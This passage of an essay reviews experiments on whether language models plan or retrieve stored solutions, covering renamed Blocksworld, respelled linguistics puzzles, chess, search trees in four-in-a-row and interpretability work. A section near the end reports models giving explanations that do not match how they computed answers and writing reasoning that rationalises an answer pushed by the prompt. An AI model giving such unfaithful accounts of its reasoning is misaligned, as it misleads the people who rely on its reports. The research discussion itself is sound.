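A template is a solution with gaps to fill. Templates could solve many of the problems in the 2023 experiments, because small Blocksworld problems have few distinct forms. If the goal specifies the position of every block, there are only 26 different three-block problems and about 2,100 five-block problems, ignoring the blocks' names. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on 1,000 problems and tested it on the other 600. It solved 122, whereas the original model had solved 6 with an example in the prompt. Kambhampati thinks such training turns planning into retrieval from memory, and he may be right in this case because there are so few forms to learn.

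However, filling in a template can take work. The smallest Grand Challenge problem fits the template "clear both blocks, then stack one on the other". To use it, Gemini had to work out from a scrambled list of 50 blocks which ten were in the way and in what order, which it could not have memorised.

Whether this work counts as planning depends on Kambhampati's distinction between planning knowledge and assembly. Planning knowledge includes what the actions do, standard recipes and past cases. Assembly means combining that knowledge into a plan that can be carried out, even when the steps towards one goal interfere with another. He argues that many reports of planning by language models used tasks in which such interference hardly matters. This criticism applies to High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where the solver can clear each goal block separately. It applies less to Interleaved Harvest,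 where the goal blocks get in each other's way. Most of Gemini's valid plans for that task were longer than necessary. Sceptics can find some support in those wasteful plans, but not in the all-or-nothing results.

A model can also retrieve a general method, which is the first step of procedure execution, but this does not rule out planning. People also reuse methods they have learned, such as long division, instead of rediscovering them for each problem. If the learned method is a search, then carrying it out is planning, even for those who reserve the word "planning" for search. If it is a fixed routine, such as putting every block on the table first, they would say the model is not planning, but they would have to say the same of a person who used that routine.

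Kambhampati sets a higher standard, counting a shortcut as reasoning only if the solver can show from first principles that it gives the right result. Many people who do long division correctly would fail that test. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell memorising from solving in people too.

AI researchers have long treated retrieval as a possible part of planning. In case-based planning, which dates from the 1980s, a program looks up an old plan for a similar problem and adapts it. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this approach to their own system, in which GPT-4 supplies a plan and LPG adapts it. A model that did both jobs would be retrieving and planning at once.

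### How much evidence is a binary profile?

A binary profile could still make retrieval somewhat more likely. How much more depends on how often each explanation would produce one. Suppose that a model which retrieves its plans has an 80% chance of showing a binary profile, that a model which executes a procedure has a 60% chance, and that we initially consider the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of retrieval after we see a binary profile is

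(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

The observation moves us from 50% to 57%. What matters is the likelihood ratio, 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. The numbers are only illustrative, but the effect of changing them is instructive. If the 80% for retrieval stays fixed, the result depends on the other figure:

| Chance of a binary profile under procedure execution | Probability of retrieval after seeing one |
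|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 94% |

We could be 94% confident of retrieval only if we believed that a model following a procedure almost never shows all-or-nothing success. That is hard to defend, given limited working memory and whole-answer marking. Adding search as a third explanation weakens the inference further. If search has a 40% chance of producing all-or-nothing success and all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of retrieval rises from 33% to 44%.

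Finding the same profile in many puzzles is weaker evidence if the results share a cause. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise a 50% prior to about 93%. But if one token limit or marking rule produces the profile in all ten puzzles, they are much closer to one observation than to ten.

The figures should also differ between puzzles. All-or-nothing results are very weak evidence of retrieval in High Towers, where the obvious method can't produce a mediocre plan. They would be stronger evidence in a sliding puzzle, where a mediocre plan is possible. If their probability there were 80% under retrieval and 20% under procedure execution, they would raise the probability of retrieval from 50% to 80%. On the same figures, graduated results would lower it from 50% to 20%, and the strongest models had graduated results in Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles.

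## Which changes to a task separate retrieval from working a problem out?

All-or-nothing success is weak evidence of retrieval, because solvers that don't retrieve their answers can produce it too. A more direct test is to change a task so that a stored solution no longer helps but the reasoning required stays the same. A model that retrieves its answers should then do much worse, while one that executes a procedure or searches should do about as well as before. Researchers have renamed the parts of a problem, moved it away from familiar cases, changed its numbers, and given models problems that nobody had solved. Most of these changes also affect something besides familiarity, so the results need careful interpretation.

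### Renaming the actions and objects

Renaming the blocks and actions in a Blocksworld problem does not change its solution. New names should sharply reduce a model's performance if it succeeds by recalling plans associated with words like "unstack" in its training text, but they should have little effect if it works from the rules in the prompt.

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with the names changed to disguise it. One form used real words with unrelated meanings, and the other used random names. GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems in the first form and one in the second. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions solved seven in the first and five in the second. But GPT-3 had solved only six of the 600 ordinary problems, so changing the names could lower its score only slightly.

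The comparison became more informative as models improved. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested ten non-reasoning models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but only 0.8% of the disguised versions of the same problems, and no model reached 5% on the disguised set. This result did the most to support the approximate-retrieval position.

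When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised problems back into ordinary ones, GPT-4 still solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the ordinary problems. Even a model that could only retrieve stored plans should have been able to use them after restoring the familiar names. GPT-4 evidently had trouble translating and planning in one answer, and this may explain part of the original drop on the disguised problems.

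The same study tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string version also used a more formal prompt, so the names may not explain all of the additional drop. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found a similar gap in a delivery puzzle called Logistics, with 94% of ordinary problems solved and 52% of disguised ones.

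Corrêa and colleagues used much larger problems, with up to 477 blocks instead of five, and replaced every name with a random string. Their 360 tasks cover eight kinds of planning problem. Conventional planners ignore the meaning of names, so the disguise makes no difference to them. The Gemini 3 results come from a 2026 revision of the study:

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Second as a share of first |
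|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer tasks than the best conventional planner. Small differences in these figures mean little, because each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 disguised Blocksworld tasks and 35 ordinary ones. But DeepSeek-R1's fall from 19 to 3 on the same tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

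A model can still pass this test by retrieval if it recognises the disguised puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it regularly identified Blocksworld, two grid puzzles and a delivery problem from their structure alone, but never the other four kinds of task. The disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had kept its score up, the drop should have been larger on the kinds it did not recognise. This is fairly good evidence that its success did not depend mainly on recognition, although a model might still apply a stored method without naming the puzzle in its trace.

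A model can also fail the test without having retrieved anything. Meaningful names help any solver keep track of what it is doing, and the computer science students who predicted what programs would output also did worse when the names were uninformative or misleading. Random strings also add work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces for the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

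The near-total failures of 2023 and 2024 have therefore shrunk to a modest loss in the strongest models. Those models do not depend on familiar wording, which also fits Gemini 3 Pro's results when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as a graph. They may still depend on familiar structure, which renaming does not change.

### Linguistic puzzles in a new spelling

Some tasks have to be disguised so that a model can't rely on background knowledge. In the translation puzzles of linguistics competitions, for example, a model that already knows some of the language can skip inferring its rules. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut from 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems by changing the spelling.

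Swapping letters at random would make many of the puzzles unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The researchers therefore kept each pair of vowels together and swapped whole pairs, so the rule still holds although the words no longer look Turkish. Experts wrote swapping rules like this for every puzzle, and the researchers used them to make up to six respelled versions of each.

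A model that relies on prior knowledge of the language should lose most of its score when the problems are respelled, while one that works out the rules should lose little. The best score was about 59% on the original problems and 48% on the respelled ones, the latter achieved by GPT-5. Losses tended to be largest for widely spoken languages. The average score across models fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and by the same amount on a Finnish one.

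Khouja and colleagues also tested models on five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, so the models can't have remembered the answers. Respelling still lowered scores by a similar amount. It kept the models from using facts about the languages, and a solver can retrieve such facts without retrieving an answer, a template or a method.

Unlike most renaming experiments, this study measured how much the disguise hurts people. The researchers randomly assigned 172 people to the original or the respelled versions of six of the easier problems. Scores were 5.7% lower with the new spelling. On the same six problems, reasoning models lost 5.8%, and all the models together lost 8.6%. Without the human figure, readers could easily have mistaken the reasoning models' loss for a sign of retrieval. The comparison covers only easy problems, though, and the gap may be wider on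 hard ones.

Unusual letter sequences might also split into unhelpful tokens. To check this, the researchers made a multilingual model process the text one character at a time, and its scores did not improve. But that model scored below 9% even on the original problems, so the question remains largely open for stronger models.

GPT-5's score drops to 29% if each question is scored by the model's worst result across its versions. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But some of the drop is due to chance. A model with an 80% chance of answering each version correctly would get all six respelled versions right only 26% of the time, even if the respelling had no effect.

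### Chess positions far from familiar play

Instead of disguising familiar problems, researchers can choose problems at different distances from anything a model is likely to have seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three sets of 500 chess positions:

- **Familiar positions** come from well-known openings and occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
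- **Nearby positions** arise after each side has made ten random legal moves, and do not occur in the database.
- **Distant positions** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered over the board at random.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. A strong chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move.

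If models retrieve moves, they should play well in the openings and worse as positions become less familiar. If they work moves out, they might still play worse in harder positions, but they should follow the rules equally well everywhere, because the rules never change. The average losses were as follows, with some of the GPT-5 figures calculated from the percentage changes in the study:

| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Distant |
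|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, least reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Illegal moves followed the same pattern. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% in nearby ones and 51.6% in distant ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and 72.0%. Approximate retrieval would be expected to produce this graduated decline in performance, because it works less well the further a problem lies from the stored cases. This is another reason not to treat all-or-nothing success as the distinguishing mark of such retrieval.

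Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. They acknowledge that the quality of the legal moves is harder to interpret, because the distant positions may simply be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but it also did worse outside the openings. Its average loss ranged from 4 in its best set of positions to 54 in its worst. It had probably seen few boards with scattered pieces either, so its results don't show whether those boards are harder or only less familiar.

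Even legality can be harder to judge in some positions than in others. A player in check may only make moves that end the check, and checks are uncommon in well-known openings. In one of the study's distant positions, White is in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed moves that did not end it. Without results from people on the same positions, we can't tell how much of the increase in illegal moves comes from legality being harder to judge.

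The limit on answer length also affected Claude's figures. The prompt allowed only a move and a short explanation, and the researchers capped Claude's answers at 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 distant positions, Claude started reasoning at length anyway and hit the cap, so the test penalised it for trying to work the position out. Without those answers, its share of illegal moves in distant positions is still high, at 54%.

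When GPT-5 could reason for longer, its loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in nearby ones and 65% in distant ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% in familiar positions and 3.8% in distant ones. This measure is biased against distant positions, because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each of them, compared with 3,400 on each familiar one. Even if it had played every distant position perfectly, cutting its loss by 100%, the improvement would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. A simpler reading is that reasoning helps a great deal at every distance but leaves a large gap.

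Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a better test would use rare but reachable positions that match common ones in pieces and number of legal moves. This would vary familiarity while keeping difficulty much closer to constant.

### The same question with different numbers

The "Alice in Wonderland" problem states how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, varied only the numbers, which hardly changes the difficulty, and gave every version to every model at least 30 times.

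A solver that understands the family of puzzles should do equally well with any small numbers, while one that relies on resemblance to other puzzles could do well with some numbers and badly with others. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. Only repeated attempts at each version revealed this nearly all-or-nothing pattern.

The researchers also asked simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The models answered these well, and most of the variation between versions disappeared, so trouble reading the numbers or adding one does not explain the results on the original question.

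Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, solved all the original versions almost every time. It also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob, although the reasoning is nearly the same. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the published puzzle had entered the model's training data.

After training on examples of the original puzzle, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from near zero to near 100% success on most of the original versions. Its success rate also rose on the Bob version, but it still failed when both names appeared. The model was retrieving a template that worked with new numbers and a new name, so anyone who tested only those changes would have mistaken the template for a general ability.

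Reasoning models did better on average but often remained inconsistent. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. One distilled model, a smaller model trained on a larger one's reasoning traces, scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 0.3% on the friends question. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that trains small reasoning models, found strong variation between versions in every distilled model it examined. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on the friends question and two harder puzzles, with little variation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

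Inconsistent answers can have causes other than retrieval. People were also inconsistent on the everyday questions that Studdiford and Lupyan asked, perhaps because logically irrelevant details can change how a solver interprets a question. The study used only four to six versions of each puzzle, enough to show that a model is inconsistent but too few to show what triggers its mistakes.

### Problems that nobody had solved

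All these tests depend on guesses about what a model saw in training. Using a problem that nobody has solved avoids the guesswork. A model that can only reproduce complete answers must fail on it.

The most famous recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the unusual release, a four-page note and source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code runs to about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate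 checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files passed, as did a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared five days later.

As with the unit distance problem, no training text contained the solution, so Claude can have retrieved only pieces of it.

According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that Claude's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Rubinstein has begun to list the published results it uses. Mathematicians build on published results too, so this reuse can't by itself show that a model did not plan. In Kambhampati's terms, the published results are planning knowledge, and the achievement is assembling them into a working argument. But the finished proof doesn't show how Claude assembled them. It could have reasoned from the goal to the steps it needed, or tried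 a great many combinations of familiar moves until one worked.

The human contribution is also hard to separate from the model's. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler setting and then directed the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Some of the high-level planning was therefore human, though he says that an important idea near the end came from Claude. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are less famous but better evidence on this point. Most of them came from a single prompt, as Torres notes, so a person had much less room to supply the plan.

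A proof in Lean is also an extreme case of all-or-nothing marking, since the checker rejects it if a single step is faulty. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, a version written without corrections would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. Proofs this long are possible because Lean reports mistakes and whoever is writing the proof can fix them. The result therefore shows what a model can do with a checker and expert guidance, but not how reliably it plans on its own, and one success is not enough to estimate a success rate.

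### Crossing familiarity with the number of steps

A model's success on new theorems rules out one extreme form of retrieval, but measuring how much it relies on stored solutions requires many problems whose length and familiarity are known. Longer problems are usually also rarer in training text, so these two properties tend to change together.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to keep its test problems out of training data, found that models solved 80–90% of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles but less than 10% of 9-by-9 ones. If a model solves 85% of puzzles with 16 cells, a constant error rate per cell would give about 44% with 81 cells, so the actual drop is much steeper. But there are only 288 completed 4-by-4 grids, and a model could have seen all of them in training. There are far too many 9-by-9 grids for that. The small puzzles are therefore both shorter and more familiar, even when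 newly generated.

The 2024 results for o1-preview come closer to separating retrieval from working a problem out. The model solved 97.8% of short Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 52.8% of the same problems with misleading names, and 23.6% of longer problems with ordinary names, which took 20 to 40 steps. Both changes lowered its accuracy, so it was neither purely retrieving answers nor working problems out independently of the names. Testing it on the longer problems with misleading names would show whether such names lower accuracy more when there are more steps.

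A cleaner experiment would assign familiarity at random. Researchers could generate Blocksworld problems with 100 blocks each, half with solutions of 10 steps and half with solutions of 100. With that many blocks, even the short problems would have far too many possible forms for a model to have seen them all. The researchers would train an open-weight model on the solutions to a randomly chosen half of each group, then test it on all the problems. Nezhurina and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained Llama on the Alice puzzle. Because the training problems are chosen at random, the familiar and unfamiliar problems should be equally difficult on average, which was not true of the chess positions.

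Consider three imaginary solvers. The retriever has stored the plans for 80% of the familiar problems and can do nothing else. The executor ignores what it has seen and carries out a sound method with 99% reliability per step. The mixture uses a stored plan if it has one and otherwise executes the method. Their success rates would be:

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar problems** | Retriever 80%, executor 90%, mixture 98% | Retriever 80%, executor 37%, mixture 87% |
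| **Unfamiliar problems** | Retriever 0%, executor 90%, mixture 90% | Retriever 0%, executor 37%, mixture 37% |

The retriever's success rate depends only on how familiar a problem is, and the executor's only on how long it is. For the mixture, the effect of length depends on familiarity. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowers its success rate by about 11 percentage points on familiar problems and by more than 50 on unfamiliar ones. A test with only unfamiliar problems could not distinguish the mixture from the executor, and a test with only short problems would show little difference between them.

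Real retrieval is less clear-cut, because a model can adapt a stored plan to a new problem. Suppose an approximate retriever succeeds at this for 90% of the short unfamiliar problems but only 37% of the long ones, which differ from the stored cases in more places. If it also matched the mixture on familiar problems, the two would have identical success rates throughout the table, even though the retriever has no general method.

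Repeated attempts could help to distinguish the mixture from the approximate retriever. If the mixture's slips are random, it has a 37% chance of solving each long unfamiliar problem on any attempt, so in ten attempts it would solve about 99% of them at least once. The approximate retriever would tend to get the same result on every attempt at a problem, depending on whether it has a stored plan it can adapt, so after ten attempts it would still have solved only about 37%. This evidence is not conclusive, because a solver that executes a method can also make the same mistake whenever it meets the same situation.

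Partial credit gives information about where plans go wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, a failed 100-step plan contains about 41 correct steps, on average, before its first mistake, and that mistake could come almost anywhere. A plan adapted from a stored one should instead go wrong where the new problem differs from the stored problem, which could be at the first action. Since the researchers chose the training problems, they could check whether the mistakes fall at those points.

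However, partial credit can reward the wrong thing. One problem in *LingOly-TOO* asks for "your iguana", addressed to several people, in the Ulwa language. The prompt gives *kahma* for "iguana", and the answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*, which looks almost right but uses the wrong possessive and puts it in the wrong place. Khouja and colleagues gave no partial credit because a score based on similar spelling would reward such answers. Counting matching actions in Blocksworld would be just as misleading. The memorised three-block plan would score six out of eight on the four-block problem, although its first action is illegal there. Counting only the actions before the first illegal one would give that plan zero.

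## What do reasoning traces and internal activity show about planning?

A model can produce the same plan by retrieving it, executing a procedure or searching, so researchers can't tell from its success rate which method it used. To find out, they have to examine its reasoning trace or the activity inside its network, alter part of it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Search trees in four-in-a-row

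Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, analyzed the reasoning traces of language models playing four-in-a-row, the board game behind much of the evidence on human planning depth. They avoided chess because it is so common in training text that a model might remember good moves. Each pair of 27 models played four games, for 1,404 games in total. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the other 14.

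GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. The current board is the root, each move the model considers making is a branch, each reply it considers is a branch of that branch, and so on. The depth of a tree is the largest number of successive moves in it, counting both players. A trace that considers two moves and looks at the opponent's possible replies to one of them therefore has a depth of 2. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5 got the depth right in 98.6% of these and the whole tree right in 75%, and most of its faulty trees were wrong by about one move.

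The trees were shallow, with average depths from 1.00 to 3.48 across models and a mean of 1.78. In a typical trace, the model considered its own move and often the opponent's reply. Estimates for people playing the same game range from four to six moves. Models with larger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Breadth, the number of its own moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. After controlling for breadth, Chen and colleagues detected no effect of depth. But breadth and depth tended to rise together, and with so few models the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

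### Which part of the tree decides the move?

A model can write about a future position without using it to choose a move. Chen and colleagues therefore compared four rules for predicting each model's choice. All four use a score, *h*(*s*), for how good a board *s* looks to the model. It adds up features such as closeness to the centre and unblocked groups of two, three or four pieces, and subtracts the same features for the opponent. The rules differ in which boards they score:

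- The **full-tree** rule scores the boards at the ends of the branches and works backwards. It assumes that the model will pick the continuation with the highest value and the opponent the one with the lowest.
- The **myopic** rule scores the board immediately after each move the model considered and ignores everything deeper.
- The **discount** rule mixes the two. The value of a board is (1 − γ)*h*(*s*) + γ*V*, where *V* is the value of the best continuation for whoever moves next. If γ is 0, this is the myopic rule, and if γ is 1, it is the full-tree rule.
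- The **no-tree** rule ignores the trace and scores the board after every legal move.

Suppose a trace considers moves X and Y, with two replies to each, and the boards have these scores:

| Move | Right after the move | After the first reply | After the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The myopic rule selects X because 5 is more than 2. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the model, so X is worth −4, Y is worth 1, and the rule selects Y. Under the discount rule, X is worth 5 − 9γ and Y is worth 2 − γ, so the rule selects X when γ is below 0.375.

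The rules predict probabilities, because models don't always play the move with the highest value. If move *i* has value *V*ᵢ, its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ).

In the example, X has a probability of 95% under the myopic rule and 0.7% under the full-tree rule. If the model plays X, that single turn strongly favours the myopic rule. The researchers fitted the weights in *h* separately for each rule and model, then compared how probable the model's moves were under each rule.

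The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In an earlier study of people, by contrast, the tree-search model predicted moves better than the myopic one. The myopic rule also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of moves in a trace helps to predict the choice.

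The result is less uniform when boards are scored differently. When Chen and colleagues used a more general set of features, the myopic rule still did better than the full-tree rule for every model, but γ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. With a γ of 0.44, the preferred move in the example would be Y. At least some models may therefore give deeper moves a little weight.

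The myopic rule also takes some account of future moves, even though it doesn't examine any replies. An opponent with three in a row and an open end will win on the next turn, and the score counts that threat. Models that gave such threats more weight won more games.

The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule, because branches end at different depths. If a trace includes a move but no replies to it, the rule scores the board just after the model has added a piece. If the trace includes a reply, the rule scores the board after the opponent has added a piece, which usually gives a lower score. Models may examine replies mainly to the moves they go on to play, and the full-tree rule would then undervalue those moves. The researchers showed with simulated choices that their method can usually distinguish the two rules, but this doesn't rule out the problem. Their results are better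 evidence against this way of working backwards than against any use of deeper moves.

### Deleting parts of the trace

To find out which text affects the choice, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model its shortened trace and made it choose a move immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise have copied the move from there. The table shows how often the move changed:

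| Text removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, with first-level paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Decision and the longest discussion of another move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

First-level paragraphs mention only moves the model could make now. Removing only the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The discussion of the chosen move therefore affects the choice, and it keeps nearly all of its effect when only the first-level text is present.

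Looking further ahead may still have helped. In a trace, the model might examine two replies to a move and then conclude, in a separate paragraph, that the move looks strong. That conclusion mentions only the model's own move, so it counts as first-level text, even though the paragraphs about the replies may have led to it. Deleting those paragraphs after the trace is finished can't undo their influence on the conclusion. A stronger test would delete each deeper paragraph as soon as the model wrote it and let the model continue without it.

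The study covers one game, and most of its models date from 2025. It also measures planning depth differently in people and language models. For people, researchers estimated depth by fitting a search model to their moves, a method that can detect lookahead they never described. For language models, researchers counted only the moves that appear in the text, so a language model that looked ahead without writing anything down would seem to plan less deeply than it did.

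Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might write out deep lines of play without using them. The network may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or it may have learned to discount distant positions because its predictions of them are unreliable. If a model has an 80% chance of tracking each move correctly, it has the right board position only 41% of the time after four moves, so ignoring that position could be sensible.

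Choosing among several moves by their immediate results is a very limited form of search. It would go wrong on the three-block problem, where putting B on C achieves one goal straight away but buries A.

### What other traces look like

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) analysed the structure of traces on logic puzzles by converting them into graphs. Each node is a claim, such as "there is a tent in this cell", and each arrow links a claim to one the model derived from it. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. They demonstrated the method on Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees according to the numbers beside each row and column.

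Their measure of efficiency, η, is high when the reasoning is concentrated on a few claims and low when it is spread over many. If a graph has *V* claims, the solution consists of *C* claims, and *H* measures how widely the reasoning is spread, then

η = (log *V* − *H*) / (log *V* − log *C*).

For example, a trace might contain 100 claims for a puzzle whose solution needs 10. If the reasoning is spread evenly over all 100 claims, *H* is log 100 and η is 0. If it is spread evenly over only 30, η is 0.52, and if over 10, η is 1.

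Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle twice, once with a focused trace and once with a diffuse one. Both attempts would count equally toward a success rate. Efficiency was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (correlation −0.05), but longer traces tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution (0.53). Failed traces were less than half as efficient as successful ones, and their first mistake came earlier.

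The graphs are somewhat unreliable. Other language models extracted the claims and the links between them, and the researchers checked 200 links by hand and found 75.5% fully correct. But links missing a premise were counted as wrong, and the overall trends were similar with six different extraction models.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people reason. They labelled about 192,000 model traces for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal or noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. They also collected 54 human traces by recording 18 people thinking aloud. In a direct comparison based on 30 hand-labelled traces, self-awareness was strongly present in 49% of human traces and 19% of model traces, and abstraction in 54% and 36%. Models worked backwards from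 the goal, a standard planning technique, more often than people did.

One of the problems is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A person explained in 166 tokens that this is impossible, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one black and one white square. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens, much of it counting squares and expressing doubt about the results. But the puzzle is famous, and the person may have remembered the trick.

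Kargupta and colleagues intended the human traces as illustrations, not as a benchmark. People also leave out many steps when they think aloud, so part of the difference may come from what they say rather than how they reason. The models can also perform better than they do with their usual habits. When prompts suggested an order of steps common in successful traces, performance on some loosely defined problems improved by up to 66.7%.

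### Why a trace may not record how the answer arose

A reasoning trace is output, like the answer that follows it. The network computes each token from the text so far, and most of that computation never appears in the text. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't check whether the trace describes the computation accurately.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59 and how it said it had done so. One internal pathway estimated that the total was near 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add in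 some other way. The model gave this explanation after the answer, however, so it is not quite the same as a reasoning trace written beforehand.

A trace can also justify an answer that the model had already settled on. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which researchers put something in the prompt that pushed models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that supported that answer, so the answer probably shaped the reasoning.

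In the four-in-a-row deletion experiment, removing all discussion of the chosen move from the trace changed the model's choice in 32–60% of turns, so the trace affected some of its choices. In the other 40–68%, the model chose the same move anyway. It may have relied on the remaining text, which still described the board and its threats, or it may have favoured the move from the start.

How much a trace matters probably depends on the task. A network can add two small numbers before writing anything, but it is unlikely to track hundreds of Blocksworld actions without writing them down. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens per step, which suggests that it used its trace as working memory, but the length alone can't confirm this. Researchers would have to change a block's position in the middle of the trace and see whether the later actions changed to match.

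### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can examine the network itself rather than the trace. At each token, the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to translate these into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. They can then suppress a feature or inject one that wasn't active, and see what the model writes.

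Lindsey and colleagues used this method on rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have chosen a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second line, and Anthropic says its researchers had expected something like this.

Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words before it changed too. Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contained the comparison with a starving rabbit. The researchers also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green" at different points in the text, but this changed the final word only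 when they did it at the line break.

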